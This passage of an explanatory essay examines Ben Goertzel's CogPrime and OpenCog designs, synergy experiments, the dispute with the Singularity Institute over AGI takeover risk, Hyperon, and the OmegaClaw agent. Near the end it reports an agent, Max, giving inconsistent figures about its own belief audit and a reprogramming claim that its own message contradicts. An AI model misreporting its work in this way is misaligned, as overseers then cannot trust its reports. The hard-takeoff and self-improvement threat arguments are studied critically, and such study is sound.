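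The other conjecture is that the translations between synergetic processes are likely to form "natural transformations", a term from category theory, the branch of mathematics that studies structures through the mappings between them. Roughly, this means that translating a problem and then solving it gives the same result as solving it and then translating the answer, although one order may take much more computation. Goertzel includes this inequality in the conjecture and expects it to hold often for synergetic processes.

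He suggests that the same scheme might apply to human thought. When deliberate reasoning gets stuck, a person may stop thinking about the problem and later find that an answer has come to mind. The indirect route through unconscious processing would then have taken less effort than reasoning directly to the answer.

Goertzel proves neither conjecture, and he calls his arguments about synergy in his own design "hand-wavy". He reports no measurements of the index in a running system. OpenCog's processes did not yet systematically choose their steps as the model assumes, although work to change this was under way.

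### Testing attention with inference

The most direct tests of synergy paired PLN with ECAN. Harrigan, Goertzel and colleagues (2014), in *Guiding Probabilistic Logical Inference with Nonlinear Dynamical Attention Allocation*, used two standard problems for Markov logic networks, a rival method that also combines logic with probability. In the first, called "smokes", a program estimates who is likely to have cancer from facts about smoking and friendship. The two methods gave these probabilities:

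| Person | PLN | Markov logic network |
|---|---|---|
| Edward | 0.62 | 0.75 |
| Anna | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| Bob | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Frank | 0.45 | 0.45 |

Harrigan and colleagues call the results "reasonably similar". The order is the same, except that Bob and Frank tie under PLN. PLN's figures for Edward and Anna, however, are noticeably lower. The comparison shows how closely the methods agree but doesn't establish which is more accurate.

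The second problem was to sort research papers into categories using their authors and citations. The full version has about 51,000 entities and 430,000 pieces of evidence, and a smaller version has 1,000 pieces of evidence. Human raters agree on the category 72 percent of the time, while simple statistical methods and Markov logic networks reach about 66 percent. The team considered PLN adequate on these problems but gave no PLN score for this one.

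ECAN added little on either problem. The researchers concluded that attention would help more when a system had to find useful facts among many irrelevant ones. They proposed adding irrelevant evidence to "smokes" and adding each paper's words, only some of which would be informative, to the classification problem.

Goertzel, Belachew and colleagues carried out the first of these proposals in *Controlling combinatorial explosion in inference via synergy with nonlinear-dynamical attention allocation* (2016). They added random smokers to the problem, each with five random associates, and varied the number of these smokers to change the amount of noise. The added smokers' smoking links had a strength of 0.2 and their friendship links 0.85.

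In each cycle, PLN took five steps of forward chaining, favouring Atoms with high short-term importance (STI). When PLN reached a surprising conclusion, the system raised that conclusion's STI, and ECAN then spread some of it to related Atoms. A conclusion counted as surprising if it differed from what was typical. For example, "Bob smokes" was surprising if Bob was much more likely to smoke than the average person the system knew about. The team used a formula that exaggerated large differences, so a difference of 0.5 counted for more than twelve times as much as a difference of 0.1.

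The researchers averaged their results over 100 runs. With ECAN, PLN needed a somewhat erratic number of cycles to reach the right conclusions about Anna, Bob, Edward and Frank. Above a very low level of noise, that number stayed in about the same range as the noise increased. Without ECAN, PLN failed to reach them at any appreciable level of noise, though it would have done so eventually, after a huge amount of time.

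This is the clearest evidence for the weak claim, and the researchers had predicted the effect two years earlier. But they had altered the problem to suit ECAN, and they adjusted ECAN during the experiments. When the attentional focus grew too large and filled with noise, they capped it at 30 Atoms. They also changed how the system balances rent and wages, because the old method made it erratic. They did not test the adjusted version on a different problem.

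The noise may also have been unusually easy to ignore, which might partly explain why adding more of it did so little harm. All the strangers had the same low strength for smoking, so adding more of them pulled the average toward 0.2 and could have made the real smokers stand out more. Irrelevant facts that were surprising would have been a harder test.

A more serious weakness is that Goertzel and colleagues compared ECAN only with unguided search. Unguided forward chaining is especially vulnerable to irrelevant facts because it doesn't start from a question. The 2014 team had used backward chaining on "smokes", and that method would probably have left out most of the strangers. A simple rule that favoured facts closely connected to Anna might also have worked. Without such comparisons, the experiment shows that PLN needed some guidance but doesn't establish that ECAN had to provide it.

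The experiment also does not show that both directions of the feedback mattered. ECAN guided PLN, and PLN's surprising conclusions guided ECAN, but the researchers did not test either direction separately. They also counted cycles instead of computing time, which leaves out any extra time ECAN took to run as the AtomSpace grew. They described the problem as a toy and said that larger problems would need further work.

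### Other combinations

Researchers also tried to combine perception with logic. *Integrating Deep Learning Based Perception with Probabilistic Logic via Frequent Pattern Mining* (O'Neill, Goertzel and Sanders, 2013) addresses translation between DeSTIN, the deep learning system for perception, and PLN. It uses an algorithm that finds frequently recurring tree-shaped patterns, which PLN can reason about. Synergy requires a translation method of this kind, but having one doesn't show that either system performs better with the other's help.

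In *Speculative scientific inference via synergetic combination of probabilistic logic*, Goertzel, Geisweiller and colleagues (2015) applied MOSES and PLN to gene expression data, which record how active different genes are. MOSES found patterns in the data, and PLN generalised them using a biological ontology, a structured catalogue of what genes do and how they are related. This resembles the step from ties to tuxedos in the playmate example, but with real data. It is a case study of MOSES helping PLN, whereas the 2011 definition of synergy requires the help to be mutual.

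In a later study of the genetics of longevity, *Embedding Vector Differences Can Be Aligned With Uncertain Intensional Logic Differences*, Goertzel, Duncan and colleagues (2020) used PLN to explain connections that machine learning had found. In one example, PLN inferred that the gene ITPR3 belongs to a set of genes that become more active with age. The conclusion was very tentative, with a strength of only 0.12 and a weight of evidence of 0.06. The researchers attribute it partly to ITPR3's similarity to another gene, ITPR2, but the inference record they print compares ITPR3 with FCGR2B instead.

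The same study proposed guiding PLN's search with DeepWalk, a neural method that treats paths through the AtomSpace like sentences and gives each node a vector, or list of numbers, based on what appears near it. The difference between the vectors for "B cell differentiation" and "T cell differentiation" roughly matched the difference between those for "B cell proliferation" and "T cell proliferation". The researchers found a similar match when they compared the properties of these concepts in PLN's terms.

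If this correspondence holds widely, PLN could look for intermediate steps among the Atoms whose vectors lie between those of its premises and its intended conclusion. This would narrow the search with little computation, but Goertzel and colleagues had examined only a few examples and had not yet tested whether this method made inference faster.

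## How the design was received and what became of it

Goertzel's team never finished CogPrime, and the parts they built ran only in small demonstrations. In 2007 and 2008, these parts controlled virtual dogs that learned tricks from human players through imitation and reward. In 2009 and 2010, the team used OpenCog to control a small humanoid robot, the Nao, in simple ways, and later to control game characters that built things out of blocks. These projects showed that several components could run together, but none came close to the "car man" of the robot preschool.

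Individual components of OpenCog found commercial users, and by 2017 more than fifty companies, including Huawei and Cisco, were reportedly using the software. That is some evidence that the tools were useful, but a company that runs MOSES on its sales data isn't running CogPrime, so its success doesn't test the synergy hypothesis. Hanson Robotics also used OpenCog in its humanoid robots, which the public tended to overestimate. In *Wild Times in the AGI Lab*, Goertzel recalls taking great pains to explain that the company's robot Sophia was less self-aware than it appeared, but many people didn't listen.

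### Criticism from developers and colleagues

Some of the most practical criticism of OpenCog came from its own developers. Goertzel, Bogdanov and colleagues write in *OpenCog Hyperon* (2023) that it was hard to scale up and hard to use. Two of the developers, Alexey Potapov and Vitaly Bogdanov, had connected it to Torch, a deep learning library, so that neural networks and symbolic reasoning could work together. The connection worked, but OpenCog ran much more slowly than the neural networks, especially when the networks ran on graphics processors.

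Slow software is a serious problem for a design that depends on cooperation, because every request for help takes longer. The developers blamed the software and kept the theory. They may have been right, but a slow, unfinished system can't show whether the design would have worked on a faster one.

Other AGI researchers were interested in CogPrime but not persuaded by it. Goertzel admitted in 2010 that most of his friends in the field respected his work without being "quite as enthused about it as I am." Pei Wang, who helped build Novamente's system, went on developing his own, NARS, which uses a single logic for reasoning, learning and planning. That choice challenges CogPrime's use of different methods for different jobs, because if one method can do all these jobs, a designer doesn't have to make many methods fit together. Goertzel's own requirement is loose enough to allow some single-logic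 systems. The two approaches have since moved closer, and a version of NARS now runs on OpenCog's successor.

Luke Muehlhauser, then executive director of the Singularity Institute, raised a different objection. In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (2012), he and Goertzel disagree about how far probability theory should govern a mind. Muehlhauser would build an AI to approximate two mathematical ideals. One is Solomonoff induction, which considers every program that could have produced the data and favours the short ones. The other is Bayesian decision theory, which picks the action with the best expected result.

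Goertzel replied that the usual proofs in favour of probability assume unlimited computing power. Cox's, for example, requires that all routes to a conclusion give it the same probability, and no real system can check them all. Muehlhauser answered that a finite mind can still approximate the probabilistic ideal, and that science works better than faith because it comes closer to that ideal. The two men mostly agree about PLN, which is an approximation of this kind. They differ over whether the ideal should shape the whole system or only one component among several. Goertzel is right that computing power is limited, but that doesn't show that his own mixture of methods uses it better.

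### The dispute with the Singularity Institute

The Singularity Institute and Novamente paid for OpenCog's start in 2008, and Goertzel took the title of director of research at the institute, though OpenCog was the only research he directed there. The relationship weakened when Michael Vassar succeeded Tyler Emerson as the institute's head. The institute then decided that OpenCog was outside its focus, and Goertzel gave up the title but stayed on as an adviser.

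Goertzel gives this history in a 2010 essay, which IEET, an institute for technology ethics, also published. He wrote it after readers of his blog told him they hoped OpenCog would fail, because they believed an AGI without a proof of its safety would kill everyone. Goertzel called this belief the Singularity Institute's "Scary Idea," which he defined as the claim that anyone who makes progress toward advanced AGI without a provably safe design is highly likely to bring about the end of the human race.

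Goertzel could find no clear written argument for the idea, so he reconstructed one from four premises:

- A mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not be friendly to humans.
- Human values are complex and fragile, so an AGI with roughly human values could soon drift into something with no respect for them.
- Once AGI reaches a certain level, a "hard takeoff", in which it rapidly makes itself far more intelligent, is fairly likely.
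- A hard takeoff that doesn't start from a provably friendly design will probably produce a system that doesn't respect people's right to exist.

He thought the conclusion made sense if one accepted the premises. He found the first reasonably plausible. (It has limited force against CogPrime, since a system that people design and then teach in a preschool is not picked at random.) He rejected the second because human values have changed greatly over history and already take many forms, which suggests that they are robust. He thought a hard takeoff was possible, but only after a system had clearly reached the level of a highly intelligent human, and he expected progress to that level to be gradual. He had no firm estimate for the fourth premise and thought it would depend on details that only experiments could reveal.

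Goertzel also doubted that anyone could prove an AGI safe. A proof about a physical machine depends on the laws of physics, which scientists keep revising, and nobody knows how to turn "friendliness" into a precise mathematical goal. He had sketched a design called GOLEM that might allow such a proof, but it needed far too much computing power to build. He proposed instead to build early AGIs, such as artificial toddlers and robot maids, and study their ethics along with their thinking. People could then decide whether to go further, pause, or build an "AGI Nanny" to guard against dangerous technology.

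The essay drew replies both for and against it. *What I would like the SIAI to publish* took up Goertzel's point that showing a danger is possible doesn't show that it is likely, and asked the institute to state its probabilities and the reasoning behind them. Defenders of the institute answered that programmers can't give an AI precise goals unless they understand those goals precisely, and that a very powerful system pursuing slightly wrong goals will cause a disaster. Another reader was puzzled that Goertzel accepted that an uncontrolled intelligence explosion might destroy everything, yet was not alarmed.

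In his 2012 overview paper, Goertzel sharpened the dispute by claiming that such a system could behave more ethically than any human and could radically improve itself. For self-improvement he had in mind automated theorem proving and supercompilation, a method of rewriting programs so that they run faster. The institute was worried about just such a machine, one that rewrites itself while pursuing goals its makers wrote down.

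The ethical claim is also hard to reconcile with the essay, in which Goertzel had argued that any general intelligence with realistic resources would have to be substantially unpredictable. A system can be reliable on average without being predictable in detail, as a good doctor is, but knowing that requires long observation. His plan for studying early AGIs would have provided those observations, but CogPrime never reached that stage, so the dispute remained theoretical.

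In his 2026 essay *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 1*, Goertzel argues that an AGI need not share all human values, as long as it never does anything catastrophic to people. He bases his case partly on people being able to see what the system is doing. They can read PLN's chains of inference, search the AtomSpace, inspect the programs MOSES produces and trace how ECAN moves attention. He also relies on a decentralised network with no single owner. Anyone could copy the code, but a copy would lose the network's shared knowledge and cooperation, so Goertzel expects it to fall behind.

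He names three weak points himself. Someone with a much weaker copy might still commit one irreversible act, such as releasing an engineered virus. A state might rebuild enough of the network's advantages for its own use. And rich participants could take over the network's government, a problem he calls unsolved. A further difficulty is that legible steps don't guarantee an understandable whole, since a person can check ten inferences about a block tower but not ten million about how to redesign the system.

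### From CogPrime to Hyperon and PRIMUS

The design was renamed PrimeAGI, but the software remained slow. Around 2020, several developers began to consider rebuilding OpenCog almost from scratch, which led to Hyperon. They called the old platform "OpenCog Classic." Hyperon keeps the AtomSpace at its centre, and Goertzel and colleagues describe CogPrime as its "historical default cognitive model."

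The main novelty in 2023 was a programming language, MeTTa. If the AtomSpace contains the expressions `(Tom is a cat)` and `(Sophia is a robot)`, a query for `($x is a robot)` returns "Sophia" as the value of `$x`. The query is also an expression that the AtomSpace can hold, so another program can find it, reason about it or rewrite it. The system's own reasoning methods can't examine ordinary Python code as knowledge in this way. The developers wanted to write PLN, MOSES and ECAN in MeTTa so that the system could inspect and eventually modify its own ways of thinking.

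Goertzel had once decided that AGI researchers should resist inventing languages, because he had seen people spend most of their careers on a language and never get to the AGI. He defends Hyperon's new language by saying that the team had already built several prototypes and knew what it needed. Even so, the project was now spending years on new foundations without having completed its first design.

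Goertzel's idea of intelligence had also broadened by 2023. CogPrime was meant to achieve complex goals with limited resources. He had since accepted much of the philosophy of David Weinbaum, known as Weaver, who sees intelligence as a self-organising process that works both to preserve itself and to grow beyond its current form. Goals may appear and disappear along the way. Hyperon is supposed to be intelligent in both senses, which makes success harder to define, because a system that drops a goal might have either failed or grown.

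*OpenCog Hyperon* (Goertzel, 2025), a paper for that year's AGI conference in Reykjavik, presented the platform as a practical path to beneficial AGI. A longer white paper late that year introduced PRIMUS, Hyperon's cognitive architecture and thus CogPrime's direct successor. MEXC's *SingularityNET Reveals Unified Framework for AGI With Hyperon and PRIMUS* (2025) describes two loops that share the AtomSpace. One pursues goals, and the other looks for patterns and improves predictions in the background.

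| Part of CogPrime | What became of it |
|---|---|
| AtomSpace | Kept, with a faster engine called MORK and a version that spreads across many computers |
| PLN, MOSES and ECAN | Kept, with new mathematics |
| Goal system | Extended by MetaMo, which manages motives, and SubRep, which handles subgoals |
| Deep learning system for perception | Broadened to neural networks in general, including language models |
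| Pattern mining | Extended by WILLIAM, which looks for patterns by compressing data |

The treatment of neural networks may be the most important change. Knowt's *Hyperon AGI and ASI Whitepaper Study Notes*, an unsigned summary, says developers can either leave an existing network outside the AtomSpace and give the reasoning system access to the network's internal activity, or store the network's numbers inside the AtomSpace, where symbolic and neural processes work on the same data. The second method resembles the close connection that CogPrime's designers had wanted for DeSTIN.

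The white paper's applications were pilot projects in games, social robotics, biology and mathematics. They show that people could use the platform, but they don't measure how much the architecture contributes.

OmegaClaw, an agent that runs continuously and remembers past conversations, is the system that most resembles a working product in 2026. Patrick Hammer of SingularityNET, the AI network Goertzel leads, wrote the first version in a couple of hundred lines of MeTTa and a little TypeScript. An ordinary large language model handles the dialogue, and a layer of Hyperon memory and reasoning, which Goertzel calls "thin but real", sits on top. The agent cannot yet control inference in sophisticated ways or invent new concepts, and Goertzel says it is not human-level AGI.

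Goertzel's main example is a dialogue about honesty with an OmegaClaw agent called Max. He and several language models had written a mathematical paper on when honesty is the best policy for an intelligent system. Max objected that a system can't correct contradictions it can't detect, and cited an earlier audit of its own beliefs about itself. Goertzel agreed and added a theorem about audits that compare beliefs across contexts. Max then connected the theorem to parts of its own software.

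The objection was good, but the rest of the example is weaker than Goertzel's account suggests. In one message the agent reported that a colleague's challenge had exposed five inflated beliefs out of seven. In a later message it said the colleague had caught two out of seven, and it used that figure to estimate a quantity in the theorem. Goertzel repeats both numbers without comment. He also announces that the agent reprogrammed itself, but in its last message on the subject the agent said that the new audit code was not running in its main loop. Since a language model produced the agent's words, the dialogue can't show how much the Hyperon layer added.

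OmegaClaw also complicates the safety case because it depends on a language model, and Goertzel regards the networks behind such models as black boxes. People can inspect the agent's symbolic memory but not most of what produces its sentences.

### A way to test synergy at last

In *Seeding RSI Toward ASI*, written the week after the 2026 AGI conference in San Francisco, Goertzel proposes letting groups of OmegaClaw agents help build their successors. The agents would add one mechanism from the research papers to the system, measure the effect, and keep or drop it. Many people at the conference were already asking agents to turn stacks of papers into an AGI. Goertzel thinks this will fail because components that work in small tests need a lot of adjustment before they work at scale, and adjusting dozens of them at once is intractable. Richard Loosemore had made a similar complaint about integrated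 designs fifteen years earlier.

The proposal also revises Goertzel and Wigmore's 2011 view of partly finished systems. Goertzel still expects occasional large jumps when enough parts are combined, but he now thinks a good component should improve at least some measurements as soon as it is added, which makes the theory easier to refute.

He proposes testing mechanisms separately and in every combination. Suppose an agent scores 40 on some task without PLN or ECAN, 46 with PLN alone and 44 with ECAN alone. If the gains added up, the agent would score 50 with both. A score of 60 would mean the two mechanisms together had added 10 points beyond the sum of their separate gains, and a score of 45 would mean they had interfered with each other. None of the earlier experiments on attention and inference made this comparison in full.

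When Goertzel wrote this, his team did not yet have the set of tests the plan required. He listed the ways the plan could fail, including that the mechanisms of PRIMUS "might fail to synergize."

### The challenge from large language models

While Hyperon's developers were rebuilding their platform, large language models advanced much further with a different approach. Goertzel had rejected a single method for every kind of memory as impractical, but a language model stores most of its information in one neural network, which developers train first to predict text and then to carry out tasks. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports that AI systems helped produce a machine-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis and several other results in mathematics within ten days in November 2026. People still chose the problems and supplied the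 initial strategies.

*OpenCog Hyperon* (2023) predicted that such models would fall short. It argued that human-level intelligence has many interdependent aspects and would defy "simplistic cognitive architectures", among which it counted language models and anything centred on them. Goertzel still held this view in late 2025. According to Mindplex's *ELI5* (2025), an introduction whose draft he corrected, he thinks that transformers, the networks behind these models, can't scale up to AGI. He would use them as components controlled by the AtomSpace.

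In a 2026 post, *OpenBGI is Building its Initial Network*, Goertzel adds that senior researchers have been leaving the large AI companies in unusual numbers, and he takes this as a sign of growing doubt about language models. People leave jobs for many reasons, though, and their departures are at best evidence of what they believe. The models' performance is better evidence, and much of it goes against him. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), from the AGI Society, which Goertzel chaired in 2021, assesses OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra against tests that researchers had proposed for general intelligence. One of these tests, ARC-AGI-3, requires a system to work out the goal and rules of unfamiliar environments without instructions. Astra scored 62.7 percent with the standard software and 99.9 percent with software that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next.

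That difference partly supports Goertzel, since it shows how much a model can gain from memory that lasts beyond a single request. But the software preserved the model's own reasoning and didn't need an AtomSpace or a separate logic.

He has a better reply in his definition of intelligence, which takes resources into account. Large models need enormous data centres, while he says Hyperon can run on networks of ordinary computers. If Hyperon matched them with a fraction of the resources, it would be more intelligent by his standard. In 2026 he was optimistic that his team would soon outperform the large companies' models in some practical ways. But his original judgement was about what was practical, and language models have already done much more than he expected of a single approach.

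One could also interpret the strongest current AI systems as examples of cognitive synergy, though this is not an experimental result. For example, a language model can find a promising proof but may make a subtle mistake somewhere in a thousand steps, while a proof checker catches every invalid step but cannot suggest what to try next. When an agent writes a proof, reads the checker's error messages and tries again, each program helps the other past a bottleneck. Translating between them takes little work because the model can write directly in the checker's language. This fits the weak claim of the synergy hypothesis well.

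It fits CogPrime's stronger requirements less well. The checker and the model exchange finished text, as the components of a loosely coupled hybrid do, and neither uses the other's internal state. The model also does nearly all the creative work. Mindplex makes the same distinction, describing the neural model as the "boss" that calls symbolic tools, an arrangement Hyperon is meant to reverse. Yet OmegaClaw also relies on a language model for its dialogue, and Goertzel now plans to let his agents call specialist programs such as theorem provers instead of learning every skill themselves. Testing whether the AtomSpace should be in charge would require comparing the two arrangements using the same model and computing budget.
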